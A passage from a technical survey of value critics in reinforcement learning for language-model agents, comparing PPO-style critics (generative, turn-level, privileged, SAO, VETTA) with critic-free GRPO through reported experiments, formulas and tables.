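Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that the more basic difficulty is asking a network for a value in a single pass. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict one fixed policy's results. The larger critics were no more accurate, and accuracy varied a lot between random seeds. Their *generative critic* writes out its reasoning about the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the right forecast depends on which policy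 will finish the solution. They taught the critic the format with examples by GPT-5, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Given eight possible next steps, the generative critic picked the best one 33% of the time, against 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. The policy improved much less, averaging 51.9% over six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. SP³O's results also suggest that single-pass critics could improve with better training.

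### Turn-level and privileged critics

An agent's critic has fewer steps to learn over if it estimates value once per turn instead of once per token. ArCHer, by Yifei Zhou and colleagues (2024), does this with two levels. At the upper level, a critic estimates the value of each complete message, learning by bootstrapping from one turn to the next. At the lower level, a policy gradient trains the model's choice of tokens, using the message's advantage as the reward. A conversation of 20 messages is then a 20-step problem for the critic, even if it contains thousands of tokens.

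AgentPRM, by Sanjiban Choudhury (2025), also assigns values to whole actions. It uses sampled episodes to estimate the final reward that follows each action, then fits a network to those estimates. The network learns to predict the same quantity as a critic, although PRM stands for "process reward model" and the policy trains against the network's scores.

Li and colleagues' Turn-PPO stays closer to ordinary PPO. Its critic estimates value at the last token of each user message or tool reply, just before the policy responds. Li and colleagues argue that a token-level critic has to be trained on two very different kinds of step, since the state grows by one token within a response but by an entire web page or error log between responses. They expect such a critic to learn an average that fits neither.

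They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on WebShop and Sokoban. The table gives average rewards.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
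| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The critic mattered most for stability, since neither form of PPO collapsed. The gain from turn-level values was small on WebShop and clearer on Sokoban. Turn-PPO also clips whole turns, which removes far more of the policy's updates, so the turn-level values may not account for all of the gain.

Li and colleagues could also set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and $\lambda$ to 0.9 per turn, whereas in their token-level runs both had to be 1. The critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's. Training worked best when each attempt in a batch came from a different task, probably because the variety kept the critic from overfitting to a few tasks.

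A critic can also use information that the agent lacks, because the developer discards the critic after training. Suppose a support agent succeeds 90% of the time when the order database is complete and 10% of the time when records are missing, and the two cases are equally common. The agent's input doesn't show which case it is in. An ordinary critic predicts 0.5 at the start, so at $\lambda=1$ a success with the complete database gives the first action an advantage of +0.5. A *privileged critic*, which receives the state of the database as input, predicts 0.9 and gives the action an advantage of +0.1. The average gradient is the same, because the agent's choice cannot depend on information it doesn't receive, but the gradient is less noisy because the critic's prediction accounts for whether records are missing.

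SWEET-RL, by Yifei Zhou and colleagues (2025), uses this idea for agents that write code or design web pages with a simulated human partner. The critic reads a reference solution that the agent never sees. It learns from pairs of better and worse conversations to score each reply, and DPO then trains the policy to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods for multi-turn training. The approach requires a reference solution or other useful hidden information, which is usually available for simulated tasks but often missing for real customers' requests.

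### Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO)

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for a token-level critic in agent training. Its method, SAO, trains asynchronously with one attempt at each task, like FlashREINFORCE, but uses a critic instead of the batch average as its baseline.

Like GLM-5, SAO handles policy lag by masking tokens whose probability ratio falls outside a fixed band. The band was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs and 0.2 to 4 in the coding runs.

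#### Skipping the tool's text

The critic makes forecasts at tokens, and SAO has to carry credit from one response to the next across the tool's reply. Let $a_{i,N}$ be the last token of response $i$ and $a_{i+1,0}$ the first token of the next response. *Skip-observation GAE* links the two directly:

$$\delta=r_t+\gamma V(a_{i+1,0})-V(a_{i,N}),\qquad \hat A(a_{i,N})=\delta+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A(a_{i+1,0})$$

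Within a response, skip-observation GAE works like ordinary GAE. Suppose the agent opens a 5,000-token web page. If the trainer counted the page's tokens as steps, credit from the final answer would be multiplied by $\lambda^{5000}$ as it passed back through the page. Skip-observation GAE multiplies it by $\lambda$ only once and never uses the critic's forecasts from the middle of the page.

Hou and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe this as filtering out the randomness of the environment's feedback. The forecast at $a_{i+1,0}$ still depends on what the page contained, so a mediocre query still gets credit if it happens to find a useful page.

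#### Training the critic

SAO takes its general approach from VC-PPO and VAPO. It pretrains the critic on much more data than before, then uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic and VAPO's formula with $\alpha=1.5$ for the policy. It also makes two further changes.

The critic gets two updates for every policy update so that it can keep up with the changing policy. After about 400 steps, its predictions explained clearly more of the variation in rewards than those of a critic that got one update per policy update.

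SAO also freezes the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. In early experiments, the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the excess came from these layers. The network's other large part, its mixture-of-experts layers, remained stable. These layers contain many small subnetworks, only a few of which process each token. Hou and colleagues train them but freeze the attention layers, on the theory that pretrained attention already picks out the relevant text.

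#### Results against GRPO

The main experiments used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The model could run Python code when solving mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it used the OpenHands agent program for up to 300 turns. Each batch held 128 episodes. SAO made one attempt at each of 128 problems, while GRPO made eight attempts at each of 16. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

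| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with SAO's token masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

Before this training, the model solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified problems. On the mathematics tasks, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its row shows the last scores before the collapse.

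Masking accounts for most of the gap between ordinary GRPO and SAO. On AIME, it added 9.3 points, and switching from groups to single attempts with a critic added another 3.8. Masked GRPO and SAO performed about equally for the first 400 steps, after which SAO did better. On SWE-bench Verified, the task most like an agent's real work, SAO leads by 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 problems, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

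#### Ablations

Hou and colleagues then changed parts of the method on the mathematics tasks.

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All of the critic's weights trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO, without SAO's masking | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of the last eight rewards on the same problem, without a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

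Freezing the attention layers made a large difference on AIME and almost none on BeyondAIME, while the second critic update mattered more on BeyondAIME. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 6.7 points equals two problems. Every change lowered both scores, but the size of each effect is uncertain.

The last row has the largest gap. An average of old rewards lags behind an improving policy and gives the same baseline at every token. VAPO, which had a critic but no masking, collapsed after about 90 steps, so a critic alone was not enough to keep asynchronous training stable.

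Another experiment simulated learning from users' feedback on single responses. A judge model rewarded good writing in a particular style, and the researchers changed the preferred style twice during training. SAO recovered faster after each change and reached higher rewards than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline.

The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training. That run is evidence that the method works at such a scale, but Hou and colleagues give no measurements from it, so we can't tell how much SAO helped.

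### Values for turns, tokens or both

SAO and Turn-PPO differ on whether the critic should estimate value at each token or at each turn. Hou and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics with Python. After 400 steps, token-level values gave 89.8% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on BeyondAIME, while the better of two turn-level versions gave 87.3% and 62.8%. They conclude that long reasoning needs the finer token-level signal.

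However, both of their turn-level versions use a different baseline from Turn-PPO. One averages the critic's forecasts over all the tokens of a response, and the other uses the forecast at its last token. Turn-PPO uses the forecast from before the response begins. In the earlier search example, the forecast was 0.40 before the query, 0.65 by its last token and 0.70 once the results arrived. Turn-PPO measures the query's credit from 0.40. The last-token version measures it from 0.65, which already includes most of the benefit of writing a good query, so the advantage leaves that benefit out. The lower scores may come from the baseline rather than from working at the level of turns.

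In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking on most of their tasks. They compared Turn-PPO with a token-level PPO that skips tool text, as SAO does, and with their own method, VETTA, which uses both kinds of value. The table shows success rates (%) for a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on a visual Sokoban and a 7-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld.

| Values for | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
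|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turns | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| Both | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

VETTA's critic has two output layers on one shared network, one for turns and one for tokens. GAE runs separately on each, and the trainer combines the results for token $j$ of turn $k$:

$$A_{k,j}=A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\Big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\Big)$$

The bar means an average over the turn's tokens, and $\alpha$ is a weight unrelated to VAPO's $\alpha$. Subtracting the average lets the turn-level value determine the turn's overall credit, while the token-level values only redistribute that credit within the turn.

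Suppose the search query is three tokens long, the critic's forecasts before each token are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.65, and the episode's reward is 1. With VETTA's token settings of $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the token advantages are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.35. Subtracting their average of 0.50 leaves +0.10, +0.05 and −0.15. If the episode had failed, each advantage and their average would have been lower by 1, leaving the same three numbers. The adjustment within a turn therefore depends only on the critic's forecasts, not on the result. On average it favours tokens that raise the forecasts for the rest of the turn, which helps only if the critic can detect such changes, and value flattening gives some reason to doubt that it can.

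The adjustment did seem to help on WebShop, where Chen and colleagues tried several combinations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Advantage used for the policy | Critic trained on | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Tokens | 44.8 |
| Token | Both | 67.4 |
| Turn | Turns | 68.0 |
| Turn | Both | 59.8 |
| Turn plus token, without subtracting the average | Both | 55.0 |
| Turn plus token, with the average subtracted | Both | 72.8 |

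VETTA's combination did best, but its lead over plain turn-level training is 4.8 points. The first two rows differ by 22.6 points even though the policy used token advantages in both. Training the critic to predict turns as well as tokens apparently made its token forecasts far more useful. This suggests the token-level runs lost to Turn-PPO partly because their critic was poorly trained, which is the problem SAO's extra pretraining and updates are meant to solve. Chen and colleagues' error margins come from repeated tests of the same trained models, so another training run could shift any of these figures.

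VETTA's critic was also very small, with only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. On ALFWorld and WebShop, it led to higher success rates than the full-depth critic and cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% and 91%, respectively. Predicting success in a text game or a simulated shop evidently takes little reasoning. Judging a half-finished proof may take more, which could explain why Shan and colleagues found a use for a critic that generates reasoning before its estimate.

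Differences in what a turn contains may also explain much of the disagreement. In Sokoban or WebShop, a turn leads to one move or click, and the exact wording matters little once the agent has chosen that action. In mathematics with Python, one turn can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, with the decisive step somewhere in the middle. Software repair has both long reasoning and many turns. SAO used token-level values for software repair, but Hou and colleagues compared them with turn-level values only on mathematics. Chen and colleagues did not test software tasks.

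## When a critic is worth its cost

Results from two methods described earlier seem to conflict on whether a critic is needed. Hou and colleagues found that SAO, which has a trained critic, did far better than a version that instead subtracted an average of old rewards. Hu and colleagues trained FlashREINFORCE stably for thousands of updates without a critic. Both methods are asynchronous, make one attempt per task and use 128 episodes per update.

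The two results are compatible, because neither paper compared a critic with the average reward of the current batch. SAO was compared with a critic-free method that used old rewards, and FlashREINFORCE was compared with methods that had no critic. The papers' scores don't show which approach is better either. Both papers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with Python, and on AIME 2025 SAO reached 97.3% and FlashREINFORCE 60.8%. But SAO's model had already learned from examples of tool use and scored 80.4% before reinforcement learning began. Hu and colleagues also don't claim that their method reaches the best attainable accuracy.

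### A comparison over 1,200 runs

The broadest direct test is *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei et al., November 2026). It varied batch size, reliance on the critic and task difficulty together across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

| | Simulated control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters |
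| Longest episode | 5, 25 or 200 actions | One response of 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Episodes per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a jointed figure run. Wei and colleagues gave the whole reward at the end of the episode, as happens when a test suite scores an agent's finished work.

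PPO and GRPO normally differ in several ways, but here both used the same update rule, with token masking like SAO's and a band of 0.5 to 5. They differed in how they computed advantages and in the number of attempts per task, which was up to 16 for GRPO and one for PPO.

The researchers varied the reliance on the critic by setting $\alpha$ in VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$ to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. In a long episode, these values give the final reward a weight of about 0.005%, 14% or 51%, respectively, in the estimate for the first action, so PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ bootstraps heavily from the critic's predictions. The critics for the language models used recent techniques, including pretraining and privileged information. They read a reference solution in mathematics and the grading tests in terminal tasks.

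### Noise against direction

A critic can make the policy-gradient update less noisy, but bootstrapping from its inaccurate value estimates can bias the update. A larger batch reduces the noise but not this bias.

Wei and colleagues describe each method with two numbers. The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, so it is 1 when they point the same way. The *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance of the update from one episode, divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is roughly

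$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

They look only at direction because common optimizers, such as AdamW, largely ignore the gradient's length.

Suppose GRPO has perfect alignment and a noise scale of 4,000, while PPO has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1,000.

| Episodes per update | GRPO's expected cosine | PPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 2,048 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

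PPO points closer to the true gradient until the batch is large enough for its tilt to matter more than GRPO's noise. With the subscripts G for GRPO and P for PPO, the two curves cross at

$$B^*=\frac{\nu_G/c_G^2-\nu_P/c_P^2}{1/c_P^2-1/c_G^2},$$

which is about 11,800 episodes in this example. If lighter bootstrapping raised PPO's alignment to 0.99 and its noise scale to 2,000, the crossover would move to about 96,500. Few developers could afford such a batch of agent episodes, so in practice GRPO would never catch up.

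The researchers tested the formula on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. The formula's typical error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's in every comparison after the first 500 updates, as it should be if the account is correct. PPO's noise scale was lower in only 66 of the 90 comparisons, so an imperfect critic sometimes failed to reduce the noise.

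### Why longer episodes are noisier

With one reward for the whole episode, REINFORCE multiplies that reward by the sum of the log-probability gradients of all $H$ actions. Each of those gradients averages to zero given what came before it, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The cross terms between actions therefore vanish, and the expected squared length of the sum is just the sum of the expected squared lengths. If each of these is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance $V$ and the noise scale satisfy

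$$V\le CH,\qquad \nu\le\frac{CH}{\lVert g\rVert^2}-1,$$

where $g$ is the true gradient. If $g$ does not shrink as episodes lengthen, the bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to $H$. When the noise itself grows at that rate, an episode twice as long needs a batch twice as large for the same accuracy.

This upper limit applies to plain REINFORCE. It doesn't cover GRPO's group baseline or PPO's bootstrapping, and it can't be used to predict where the two methods cross. In measurements, GRPO's noise scale also rose with episode length, from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah as episodes went from 5 to 200 actions. The growth was very uneven, with most of Pendulum's increase coming between 5 and 25 actions.

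### Where GRPO caught up

Wei and colleagues count one method as leading when its average score is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference. The table shows the batch size at which GRPO began to lead, or at which PPO stopped leading.

| Task | PPO with α = 0.1 | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
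| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
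| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | – | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

GRPO needed larger batches on longer episodes and on the harder control task. It overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO in six of seven settings, but it overtook lightly bootstrapped PPO only on the shorter control tasks. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored almost the same as PPO with $\alpha=1.5$. Most of the critic's benefit there evidently came from a better baseline, and little from using its predictions in place of rewards.

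In mathematics, PPO and GRPO differed little. The best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 episodes per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 episodes per update, GRPO averaged 48.3% over five test sets and the best version of PPO averaged 48.1%.

### Terminal agents and GPU-hours

The terminal agents ran commands in an isolated computer, and hidden tests scored the computer's final state. The table gives the average score, in per cent, on the test sets Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite. The untrained model scored 18.0%.

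| Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes and tied with it at the largest. At 128 episodes, PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ and GRPO both scored 17.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the difference between them came entirely from TB-Lite.

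With 128 episodes per update, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ roughly matched GRPO with 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run needed 91 H100 GPU-hours and the GRPO run 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Counting all of that pretraining toward this one run would bring its total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

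At 2,048 episodes, the critic no longer saved episodes, and GRPO reached the same score with 18% to 29% less compute than PPO. By these estimates, PPO would match GRPO's compute if its critic cut the number of episodes needed for the same score by roughly 18% to 29%. In the smaller runs, the critic cut it by 75%. The estimates leave out the cost of the processors that run the isolated computers and any fees for tools or judge models. These costs grow with the number of episodes, so including them would favour the critic.

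### What the comparison leaves open

The terminal results come from one training run per method and batch size. The standard errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points measure variation across eight evaluations of the same trained model, and a second training run could change a score by more than that. Both versions of PPO beat GRPO at both smaller batch sizes, which is some evidence that the advantage is real, but these four comparisons use only two GRPO runs, so they are not independent.

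All terminal runs also stopped after 200 updates. With four times as many updates, GRPO at 128 episodes per update might have closed the gap while using the same total number of episodes as the run at 512. Wei and colleagues tried one starting model in each language setting and did not vary the size of the critic. Their mathematics and terminal tasks differ in much more than length, so only the control tasks isolate the effect of length.

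The critic's access to the solution probably wasn't decisive, at least in mathematics. A critic given the solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for one without it, but the test averages of the policies trained with the two critics stayed within 0.3 points of each other. The researchers did not repeat this check on terminal tasks.

With 128 episodes per update, PPO covered 128 tasks, while GRPO covered only 8 because it ran 16 episodes on each. Some of PPO's lead could therefore come from seeing more tasks, which FlashREINFORCE's batch average would also allow, without a critic. In mathematics, measurements of the gradient suggest that GRPO loses little by using groups of 16, but there are no such measurements for terminal agents.

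SAO and FlashREINFORCE could both be right if batch averages and group averages perform about equally, as Hu and colleagues found, and a critic beats both when an update has only 128 long episodes. Testing this would require long-task runs that differ only in whether they subtract a critic's forecast or the batch average.

### Other comparisons on multi-turn tasks

Before choosing PPO with a full-size critic for T1, their terminal agent, Yang and colleagues trained GRPO on the same tasks with the same reward and hardware budget. They gave three reasons for preferring PPO. Two are familiar problems with GRPO, that the episodes in a group can all get the same score and that each update covers fewer different tasks. The third is that cutting off very slow episodes to save time removes the comparison within a group that GRPO relies on. In their view, the overhead of groups grows with episode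 length, while that of a critic is "real but bounded". These reasons are plausible, but they explain one team's choice and do not come from separate experiments.

Smaller tests also mostly favor using a critic on long tasks. When Li and colleagues tested Turn-PPO, only GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed. On classical control problems, *Learning Without Critics?* found that PPO did much better than every critic-free method when episodes were long and could not end early. It did not find this advantage on short tasks such as CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart and the episode ends if the pole falls. The networks in that study started from random weights, so its results may overstate how much a critic helps a pretrained model.

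The ranking also varies between tasks of similar length. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *TSR*, used PPO for Sokoban but GRPO for FrozenLake and WebShop, because earlier work had found GRPO more stable on those two. Their results suggest that the compute a critic would take could be used for search instead. During training, their agent tried several actions at each turn and kept the most promising partial episodes. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised success on FrozenLake from 48.7% to 60.7% with twice the usual number of sampled steps. Sampling four times as many ordinary episodes raised it only to 49.8%. The search needs an environment where the agent can try several actions from the same state, and on FrozenLake it used hints about the distance to the goal.

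*ProAct* (2026) argues that critics can destabilise training on long tasks. Long episodes are slow to generate, so a critic network trains on too few of them to learn precise values, and its estimates are noisy. The paper proposes estimating values by sampling instead. Its argument is in tension with Wei and colleagues' finding that critics help most when episodes are scarce. Pretraining may explain part of the difference, since their terminal critic learned from 16,000 episodes before policy training began.

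A developer can also combine the two kinds of baseline. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the critic a reference solution, the other attempts in the group with their rewards, or both. The aim is to make the critic's forecasts good enough to justify the extra infrastructure.

### What developers of agent models used in 2026

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a June 2026 survey, describes critic-free methods such as GRPO as the default for language models but reports clear benefits from critics in long reasoning. Developers' accounts are more mixed. The table draws on *GLM-5*, Hou and colleagues' paper on SAO, *AgentOmnia* (2026) from Huawei Cloud, and Yang and colleagues' paper on T1.

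| Model and training stage | Date of account | Source of the reward | Attempts and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, reasoning | February 2026 | Judge models and automatic evaluation, pass or fail | Groups of 32; group average |
| GLM-5, agent tasks | February 2026 | Software, terminal and search tasks with checkable results | Several per task; group average, no critic |
| GLM-5, final distillation | February 2026 | Earlier versions of the model, acting as teachers | One per prompt; no group average |
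| GLM-5.2, agent tasks | July 2026 | Undisclosed in the SAO paper | One per task; trained critic |
| AgentOmnia, agent tasks | July 2026 | Task-specific rules and rubrics | Groups of attempts |
| T1, terminal tasks | September 2026 | Number of checks passed | PPO with a full-size critic |

Within five months, accounts of the GLM models went from describing group averages to describing a critic for agent training. Hou and colleagues do not disclose the batch size or the critic's size for the GLM-5.2 run, and both are needed to compare it with Wei and colleagues' results.

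In GLM-5's distillation stage, each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the policy's. This gives a signal at every token from a single attempt, so training needs neither a group of attempts nor a critic.

AgentOmnia's developers keep using groups of attempts. When every attempt at a task fails, they restart the agent partway through a known correct episode, then move the starting point earlier as the policy improves. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes six open models. For the largest, its developers trained a separate expert in each of five areas, including search and tool use, with a verifier scoring the outcomes, and then merged the experts' weights into one model.
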